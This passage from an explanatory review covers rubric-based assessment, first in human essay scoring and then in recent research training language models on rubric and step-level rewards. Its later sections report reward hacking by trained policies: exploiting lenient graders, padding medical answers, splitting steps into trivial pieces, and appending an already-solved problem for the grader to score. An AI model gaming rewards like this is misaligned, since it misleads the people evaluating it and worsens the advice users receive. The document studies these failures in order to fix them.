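ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, on average. They suggested that one reason may be that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages. Human raters may recognise these as slightly off topic, while e-rater gives them credit for good grammar and structure. Perelman notes that e-rater also misses many errors with "a" and "the", which may contribute to the gap. Human raters and e-rater were therefore scoring different things, but we can't tell from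 the gap how much of it came from candidates writing for the software.

Human readers sometimes notice when students have been coached. At Brooklyn College, readers of placement essays once found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. If the rubric had given a mark for linking words, every essay in the batch would have earned that mark.

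### Evidence that rubrics help

Supporters of rubrics think critics have generalised from anecdotes. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, collected 93 critical passages from 27 publications and looked for evidence behind each criticism. With a few exceptions, they found the evidence "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only to award final marks. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, most of the criticisms that survive the review don't apply when teachers use rubrics to guide work in progress.

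The complaint about Sadler's missing counts is fair, but weak evidence of harm doesn't rule out harm, especially if few researchers have looked for it.

The positive evidence is stronger. Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, combined 21 studies that compared students who used rubrics with students who did not. They measured the difference in performance with Hedges' *g*:

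$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{rubric}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of students' scores within the groups, and *J* is a slight correction for small samples. The average effect was 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.83. If scores are normally distributed, the average student with a rubric would do better than about 72 percent of students without one.

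Studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Tests for this bias gave mixed results, so Panadero and colleagues also calculated corrected effects of 0.45 for moderate bias and 0.33 for severe bias. In 12 studies that also tested students beforehand, the rubric groups improved by 0.38 more than the others, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.75. Even the lowest estimate, 0.33, is a worthwhile gain for something as simple as giving students a rubric.

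The results vary widely, though. The effect in a new study of the same kind could fall anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70, which implies that roughly one in six such studies would find a negative effect. Panadero and colleagues tested eleven possible explanations for the variation, including students' ages, the number of criteria and the quality of the research, but none accounted for it in the main analysis. Most of the studies also combined rubrics with other help, such as feedback or model answers.

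Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues then compared 15 of the better studies in detail in *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (2025). In the successful ones, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students wrote something, got feedback on it or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. Handing out the criteria may therefore achieve little by itself. But practice, feedback and revision can improve writing without any rubric, and 15 studies are too few to separate their effects from the rubric's.

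The eleven explanations did not include whether researchers had scored the outcome with the same rubric they had given the students. If they had, an effect of 0.57 could mean that students wrote better, that they learned to include what the markers were looking for, or both. Supporters expect rubrics to help students plan and monitor their own work, which should last beyond one assignment, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Across five studies, the effect on planning and monitoring was 0.23, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.60.

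*The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* compared American eighth-graders who received a rubric for each of three essays with eighth-graders who wrote the same essays without one. The pupils with rubrics could later name more of the criteria, but scored higher on only one of the three essays. If rubrics reliably improved writing, or if pupils could easily earn marks by complying, scores should have risen on all three. A higher score would also be hard to interpret, because the rubric for the persuasive essay asked for reasons against the writer's own claim, which a pupil could supply just to satisfy the rubric.

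### Measuring what the students were not taught to aim at

Telling whether students have learned or only conformed to the rubric's wording requires a second measure that they were not given. Readers who have never seen the rubric could compare essays from both groups without knowing which is which, or the students could write on a new topic some months later without the rubric. They should still do better than the control group if they have learned something general, but most of the advantage should disappear if they have learned only to satisfy the wording. The BABEL essays are the extreme case, since their advantage disappears when a person reads them.

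Some shrinkage is normal, because a less reliable measure makes any real difference look smaller:

$$\text{observed gain} = \text{real gain} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose teaching with a rubric improves students' writing by half a standard deviation. The observed gain will be 0.45 if scores on the taught rubric have a reliability of .81, and 0.35 if the measure is one reader's overall impression with a reliability of .49. Lower reliability alone can therefore explain a drop from 0.45 to 0.35, so that drop isn't evidence of surface conformity. A drop to 0.05 would be hard to explain except by surface conformity, provided that the second measure covers what the students learned. Students who have learned to answer objections may do no better on a spelling test, for example, but that doesn't show that the rubric failed.

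A gain on both measures can also mislead if the measures share a weakness. Long essays and confident prose may impress even readers who have never seen the rubric, so the second measure should have different faults from the first. For example, an examiner could question students about their essays, since a student who has memorised a paragraph of objections will struggle to say which one worries her most.

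The test works even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a hospital teaches junior doctors with a rubric that gives marks for stating the risk of an operation, respecting the patient's wishes and mentioning alternatives. Their advice about the frail man with the bowel tumour now includes a line about a stent. The hospital could then give a new case, a woman of 84 whose kidneys are failing, to these doctors and to colleagues who never had the rubric. Geriatricians who don't know the rubric would say whose advice they would rather follow. Doctors who learned to look for alternatives should ask whether she might prefer to manage her symptoms without dialysis, while those who learned only to mention a stent will have no alternative to suggest. Researchers can test a trained model the same way, as long as they keep the second measure out of its training.

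## Training language models on whole-answer rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained language models to score well on rubrics, then judged the answers by a second measure they hadn't used in training. The rubrics covered whole answers rather than single steps, and most of the questions were medical.

### How criteria become a reward

For each training question, a person or a model writes a separate rubric. The formula given earlier, in which *g*ₖ is 1 if criterion *k* is true of the answer and 0 if not, left out criteria that describe faults. These have negative weights, and with them included, the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is

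$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns credit for each good point it makes and each fault it avoids, and the total lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the advice about the frail man with the bowel tumour, and the policy produces three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
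| Explains what the operation could mean for his wish to stay at home | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends a geriatric assessment | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions a stent | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Makes a false medical statement | −2 | no | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Answer A earns 4 + 3 for its two good points and 2 for avoiding falsehoods, for a total of 9 out of 12. Answer C makes all three good points but gives the death rate as one in a hundred, when it is about one in ten.

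The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 0.75, so training makes answer C more likely and answer B less likely, and leaves answer A alone. Mentioning the stent earned more reward than getting the death rate right.

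Some developers instead subtract the penalties and divide by the positive weights only, which gives scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. The two versions have the same effect after GRPO standardises the scores, unless a score falls below zero and the program clips it.

### The case for rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025; ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Larger models used a reference answer to write criteria for each question, seven or eight on average. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 answers to each question.

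For comparison, the team trained other copies of the model on simpler rewards. For one copy, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. For another, it rated each answer against a reference answer. The best rubric method beat the unguided ratings by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative to the baseline's score, not percentage points.

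Both gains came from having the judge read the answer with the rubric in view and give a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that the weighted sum performed somewhat worse, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

Much of the benefit also came from the reference answers. In a further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, unguided ratings led to a score of 23.9 percent. Ratings against a reference answer led to 31.7 percent, a rubric written without one to 32.0 percent, and a rubric written from one to 35.9 percent. Rubrics written by physicians did no better, at 34.8 percent. In another comparison, the score was 37.2 percent with or without the criteria about faults.

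The HealthBench gains are weaker evidence than they look, because HealthBench also scores by rubric and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. The model could have learned what that grader accepts. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model learned something useful.

### Credit for points the answer did not make

Ten months later, Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, looked for reward hacking in this kind of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways a rising score can mislead. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

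The team studied the first by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in medicine and twice in science, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent in each field. The panel never supplied a training reward.

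Every 25 updates, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. Let *N* be 1 for each of these and *J* be 1 if all three panel members rejected the credit. The rate of wrong new credit is

$$\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k}$$

with the sums running over every criterion of every test question. With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise with the weak grader in medicine as the original one with 7 billion.

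Some of this is noise. A verdict that changes at random from no to yes counts as new credit, and these changes make up a larger share of new credit once a policy stops improving. But noise alone would not keep raising the training reward, which continued to rise with the weak grader after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by update 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by update 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 percent and stayed at about that level.

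The team sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three groups of similar size. For example, if a criterion requires the surgical advice to recommend a geriatric assessment and explain why, a grader might wrongly credit an answer that recommends the assessment without giving a reason, one that only implies an assessment would be sensible, or one that discusses geriatric care in general. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three groups made up nearly the same proportions of each grader's errors.

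The strong grader's errors are harder to interpret. On a separate set of medical answers marked by human experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong, and some of those 15 to 21 percent may have been fair credits.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The second problem remained even with a better grader. The panel compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained by the strong grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric.

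The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the disagreement is between analytic and holistic judgement rather than between different judges. Klein and colleagues scored American pupils' science answers both ways and found that, after correcting for error, the two methods ranked the pupils almost identically. But those pupils, unlike the medical model, had not trained on the scoring criteria.

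The judges without the rubric also rated five separate qualities and the whole answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, not what it avoids. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent depends on the absence of something, such as a false statement. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can ramble or mislead. During training, the share of presence-based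 criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly. Answers also nearly tripled in length. Medical checklists had similarly favoured thorough students over experts who skipped steps.

When shown the criteria before it answered, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics by the panel's strict count. Without them it scored 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised that above 0.38. The untrained model could already make most of the points the rubrics listed, which suggests that training partly had to teach it which points a rubric was likely to list.

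Factual correctness ratings may have fallen because answers contained more claims, without the model becoming less accurate claim by claim. Answers that met more presence-based criteria than other answers to the same question tended to contain more claims (correlation .44) and more false ones (.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−.01). The judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of errors. If one claim in twenty is false, an answer with 20 claims will contain about one error and an answer with 60 about three, which lowers the rating from 5 to 3. Reading three false statements is still worse for a patient than reading one.

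All this evidence about the mechanism is correlational, because the team did not change the balance of the rubrics and retrain. The reference judges were also models, and each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to luck. On HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5 percent of the weight is absence-based. There, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent of the questions where they reached a clear majority. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench differs in its questions as well as its rubrics.

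### Missing criteria or the wrong way to add them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause experimentally. The study kept the medical criteria word for word, changed how the reward combined them, and trained Qwen3-4B three times with each version of the reward. It measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that training never used. One of those physicians' criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in surrounding text.

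| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion about relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping makes it harder to offset a weakness on one criterion with strength on another. Suppose a policy mentions a stent half the time and properly weighs the man's independence one time in ten, and each criterion has a weight of 1. If the scores are summed, raising the stent rate to nine times in ten adds 0.4 to the expected score. If the criteria are grouped, so that an answer earns the combined weight of 2 only when it meets both, and the two successes are independent, the same change adds 2 × (0.09 − 0.05) = 0.08. With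 the stent rate at nine in ten, raising the rate of weighing his independence from one in ten to five in ten adds 0.4 to the summed score and 0.72 to the grouped score.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes affect the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the criteria were grouped, merely naming an item did not raise the score.

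Length alone does not explain the damage. The tighter limit cut answers from 11,700 to 6,800 characters but hardly helped, while the policy trained on one holistic score did better with answers of 10,700 characters. However, even under the tighter limit, answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, which averaged 3,000 characters.

The researchers attribute the loss to the sum, but their figures are also consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Replacing the sum with a holistic score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Keeping the sum and adding one criterion, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. Making both changes recovered 18.1 points and brought appropriateness to 44.1, still ten points below where it was before training. The rubric therefore seems to have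 been flawed both in using a sum and in lacking that criterion. The researchers note that the added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of its benefit comes from something close to training on the test.

How developers use the rubric may also matter. A copy of the model trained to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. Those answers may have been better than anything the small model could write. But choosing among finished answers also avoids giving the model hundreds of updates in which to learn what the grader overrates.

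### Whether the holistic judges are the biased ones

Someone who trusts the rubrics could reply that the trained models did improve, and that judges without a rubric dislike long answers. The instructions in the May study offer some support for this reply. Judges had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to prefer a shorter accurate answer over one that "lists many items but gets several wrong". A judge following those instructions is applying a short rubric of its own, which penalises what the training rewarded.

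*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the reply in four fields. Two judge models, neither used as the grader in training, compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge chose the untrained model's answer.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
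| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's writing, but in medicine both preferred the untrained model, so a general bias against long or rubric-trained answers doesn't explain the medical result. Three judge models also applied the physicians' criteria, and all scored the trained model lower than the untrained one. The gap ranged from 8 points, for a judge related to the training grader, to 28.

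In science, by contrast, the two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but far more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna to the repetition. A student revising for an exam might prefer the more complete answers, while a busy chemist might prefer the less repetitive ones. The disagreement therefore looks more like an unresolved dispute about what an answer is for than an error by either judge.

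So the reply fails for medical advice, though it may be right for science. Even in medicine, the evidence comes from models applying physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 to their 0.65 on a measure of accuracy that weights passes and failures equally. It fell furthest behind on complex responses, where the judgement matters most. None of these experiments had doctors or patients read both answers and choose between them.

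### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy exploits fixed criteria, varying them might help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every update. All answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable, and testing uses the full rubric. An answer that is better in many ways will usually still score higher whichever criteria remain, while an answer that gets ahead by exploiting one criterion loses its advantage whenever that criterion is removed.

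They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to new questions. Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score over updates 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on the hard part of HealthBench. Dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping nothing.

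Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 percent and then fell by 21.5 points, while the model with half its criteria dropped peaked at 69.8 percent and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than either run ended with.

Deciding when to stop training requires a measure other than the training reward, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

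Most of the dropout results come from a single run each, and the largest medical gain did not recur when Yang and colleagues repeated the run. The 4-billion-parameter model first scored 26.2 percent with half its criteria dropped and 23.2 percent without dropout, a gain of 3.0 points. The repeated dropout run scored 23.1 percent.

That repeat also affects their second proposal, which is to drop similar criteria together. If three criteria restate one requirement, dropping each with a probability of one half removes the requirement only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. Block dropout did better in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

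Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the answers with a rubric, so the study shows that dropout can reduce false credit from a weak grader, the first of the two failures. It did not test whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the answers.

### Revising the rubric

Another remedy is to rewrite the criteria when policies learn to meet them too easily. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) first show how lenient a grader can be. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used a model to delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, and the grader credited an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

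Their method periodically pauses training and uses the policy's recent answers to make vague criteria more specific. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must keep the original requirement and bring the grader's verdicts closer to reference judgements on held-out cases. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, but limits the increase so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

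Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research papers and has an answer key, and by about 3 points on the hard part of HealthBench. The method also requires the grader to check that the required content is present and supported, requires that a second model be able to answer factual questions from the response, and includes a factor for relevance, coherence and concision in the reward. That factor directly penalises the faults that judges without a rubric reported, so it is unclear from these gains how much the revisions contributed. In the dropout study, a different rule for reweighting criteria during training did worse than leaving the weights unchanged.

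*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a seriously flawed answer that meets every criterion, and if it succeeds, another repairs the rubric so that the answer fails. This is close to an automated version of Sadler's demand that nobody should be able to create poor work that is strong on all the criteria. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The repairs can only cover flaws that the attacking model produces and the checking model detects, and a policy in training may find others.

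Revising a rubric during training also brings back drift. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the criteria and the policy together risks feedback loops in which the criteria move towards whatever the policy already does. Scores could then rise after a revision because the policy improved or because the rubric became easier. Trend scoring on a fixed set of early answers would distinguish these two causes.

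## Training language models on step scores without a full answer key

The medical models trained on rubrics received one reward for each whole answer, so a false statement earned the same reward as the good advice around it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured the same problem in mathematics by having a judge model mark every step of 1,000 solutions by a small language model. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9 percent were right. Rewarding the whole answer reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

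Scoring each step separately could correct this if the grader can identify the weak step, but that is harder than judging the total. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 gave graders very different amounts of help. In those that gave the most, the steps came from problems with known answers, even if the grader never saw those answers. In those that gave the least, a judge model rated an unfinished answer using only its own judgment, and a similar model often then judged whether the training had worked.

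### Labelling steps by vote

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced the answer key with repeated checking. A language model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model checked each solution 16 times without knowing the answer, and the majority verdict on a step became its label. The team trained a process reward model on these labels and tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The test score is

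$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones. A grader that passes everything scores zero.

The reward model trained on votes scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a checker that had the correct answer and 63.9 for one trained on single checks without the answer. Rahman and colleagues think that having the answer biased the checker, which passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and failed sound steps in solutions that ended wrongly. This would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a solution affects how its steps are judged.

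The 1.1-point lead is too small to show that voting works better than using answers. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words in a judge model's instructions could move its score by 3 to 4 points on the harder parts of the same test. Sixteen votes cast with the answer visible might also have beaten both methods. Still, the result shows that labels made without answers can be about as useful as labels made with them, at least in mathematics.

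Voting also left many errors in place. The team marked 788 steps by hand. Their marks agreed with single checks on 76 percent of the steps and with the votes on 89 percent. If each check had an independent 76 percent chance of being right, a majority of 16 would be right about 99 percent of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the team's own mistakes, but most of it suggests that the checker repeatedly gets the same steps wrong, which more votes would not fix. In mathematics, people can find such errors by reading the steps, but if one model voted 16 times on whether the frail man's independence outweighs an extra year of life, nobody could tell a repeated mistake from a sound opinion.

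Rahman and colleagues then used a version of the reward model that explains its verdicts to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. The policy averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 percent for one rewarded for matching the known answers. The tests have answer keys, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the reward model's judgment. However, on each of two 30-question exams, the lead was only one question. The reward model examined each step but gave the whole solution a single yes or no as the reward, so the policy never received separate step scores.

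When the team did pass step scores to the policy, it learned to game several of the designs. One design used

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where *k* of the *n* steps passed and *y* is 1 if the reward model accepted the solution. A solution with three good steps and one bad one gets 0.30 from the first term. If the policy splits the good steps into nine trivial ones, it gets 0.36 without reasoning any better. The policy learned to do this, and the design did worst of the four the team tried. Another design divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into one step. Without strict rules on format, the policy also appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead.

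A more cautious design kept the overall verdict as the reward but did not reward steps marked wrong in accepted solutions or penalize steps marked right in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0 percent on three of the tests, compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. This is the study's best evidence that step scores help, although the design was also vulnerable to step-splitting unless the team added a penalty.

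The team also tried rewarding agreement directly. The policy wrote 16 solutions to a problem, and each solution received a reward if its answer matched the most common one. After about 150 updates, the policy was giving identical wrong answers and receiving the full reward. A separate checker avoids this particular failure because the policy cannot raise its score just by repeating an answer.

### Criteria for each step

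Xie and colleagues used an answer key to produce criteria for judging steps. GPT-5 attempted each of about 16,000 problems several times, and the team sorted the solutions by whether they reached the known answer. GPT-5 then compared the correct and incorrect solutions and wrote criteria that described necessary steps, common mistakes and optional insights. During training, the model being trained wrote its solution under numbered headings, and a judge model determined whether the solution met each criterion and which step the criterion concerned.

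Let *d*<sub>k,i</sub> be the points that rollout *i* earns at step *k*. The method compares them with the points that other rollouts for the same problem earned at that step:

$$\bar{d}_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here μ<sub>k</sub> is the average and σ<sub>k</sub> the standard deviation. Training adds this adjustment to the ordinary outcome reward, but only for the words of step *k*. If every rollout earns the same points at step 2, the adjustment there is zero, so the policy gets no extra reward for what it already does every time. When the team removed this normalization, the policy put all its reasoning into step 1, where it could earn every point at once, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8 percent.

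The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests with answer keys. The two rubric rows use the same criteria and the same judge.

| Training reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (best method) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score for the whole answer | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, scores attached to steps | 72.5 | 75.8 |

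Attaching the scores to steps added 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger one. This comparison isolates the effect of step scoring better than the one in *ScalePRM*, because the criteria stay the same and only where they are applied changes.

Training on step scores also reduced how often policies announced corrections and rechecked work without making progress. Policies trained on the whole-answer score often did this, probably because the rubric rewarded visible effort. On one exam, 48.1 percent of their solutions looped this way, compared with 26.5 percent after training on step scores. The untrained model looped in 56.8 percent of its solutions, so the whole-answer rubric did not cause the looping. Xie and colleagues also report that the share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5 to 46.7 percent, but the samples were small (10 of 29 solutions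 and 14 of 30), and a judge model marked the steps.

Normalization can magnify a grader's mistakes. Suppose all eight rollouts contain a sound step 2, but the judge wrongly gives one of them no credit for it. The formula gives that step −2.65, no matter how few points the criterion was worth. The outcome part of the reward gives the same score to the only wrong answer among eight. The judge's marks differed from human markers' on about one criterion in nine, so such mistakes must be common. Random mistakes partly cancel over many updates, which may be why the method still worked. With two other judge models, the smaller policy still averaged 70.9 and 71.0 percent.

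The formula also assumes that step 2 of one solution is comparable with step 2 of another. Solutions to a math problem often go through similar steps, but one answer about the frail man might recommend a geriatric assessment in its second step while another discusses his wish to stay at home. Comparing their scores would mix up the quality of each step with the order of the model's points.

*PRIME* (2026) also combines known answers with a judgement of the reasoning. Rewarding sound reasoning as well as the right answer raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 percent. Both results suggest that step scores help even when answers are easy to check, because they distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

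It also matters whether a grader approves too much or rejects too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses artificial permission rules, which let a program check exactly whether the reasons for a decision are right. Policies learned to exploit graders that approved too much, because they could repeat any wrong step that earned approval. Graders that rejected too much only weakened the training signal by withholding credit for correct steps. Process reward models are therefore at risk, since they tend to approve wrong steps that look plausible. The paper recommends erring towards rejection, though its experiments trained no model above 4 billion parameters. This advice is riskier in an open dispute, where a strict grader may reject a respectable minority view every time and so teach the policy to drop it.

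### Checking steps against professional rules

Before researchers pool the results of medical studies, they judge how likely each study's results are to be misleading, for example because its doctors could predict which patients would get the new drug. Guidelines give criteria for this judgement and rules for reaching a verdict from them. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) wrote programs that check each step of a model's reasoning against these guidelines, without using a judge model for the step rewards.

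A guideline might say that a trial has a high risk of bias if its doctors could predict which treatment each patient would get and the groups differed at the start. If a model records both faults but concludes that the risk is low, a program needs no medical knowledge to reject the conclusion. Training with such checks gave an F1 score 6.5 percent higher than training on the final label alone, and the models' final labels were much more consistent with their step decisions.

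This evaluation depends on the guideline's definition of a good assessment, not on a judge model's scoring preferences. A model could follow the guideline perfectly and still rate a study as reliable when it later turns out to be wrong. The method would suit step 2 of the surgical advice but not step 3, which no rule covers.

### Searches that end in a checkable answer

A model that answers questions by searching the web may need several queries. Researchers can check its final answer, but they rarely know which query it should have tried first. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, treat each turn of reasoning, searching and reading the results as a step. A grader with 8 billion parameters picks the relevant principles from a fixed list, such as correctness and relevance, and gives the turn a score *p*<sub>t</sub>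 between 0 and 1. A program sets *o* to 1 if the final answer exactly matches the key and to 0 if it does not. The reward for the turn is

$$r_t = p_t + o - 1$$

A search that the grader scores at 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong, while a search scored at 0.3 earns 0.3 or −0.7. Even a search with a high score therefore never earns a positive reward in a failed attempt, and the grader's score only affects how much credit or blame each turn receives.

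On seven sets of questions with known answers, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 37.5 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for the best method that rewarded only outcomes. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 40.0 and 38.1 percent. The gain is surprising because the grader judged only 61.3 percent of examples correctly in the team's own test of step grading.

The final check probably explains how such a weak grader could help. When the team used the raw step scores without tying their sign to the outcome, average accuracy on three of the question sets fell from 49.1 to 38.4 percent, below the 42.9 percent that one outcome-only method reached. The choice of grader also mattered. With any of three general-purpose models as the grader, the larger policy scored 33 to 35 percent, worse than with training on outcomes alone.

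It is less clear how much the scores helped to improve a sequence of steps. The team analyzed one 3-billion-parameter policy and found that it soon settled on a single valid search per question. With one search, there is hardly any credit to divide between steps, and the step score is mostly a second assessment of that search.

A developer would have no value of *o* for the surgical advice. A judge model could supply one by evaluating the finished advice, but its judgment would then determine whether each step earned credit or blame.

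### Three ways to label steps by opinion

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) choose how to label steps without an answer key based on whether the task has clear steps and how much compute it takes to complete a partial answer.

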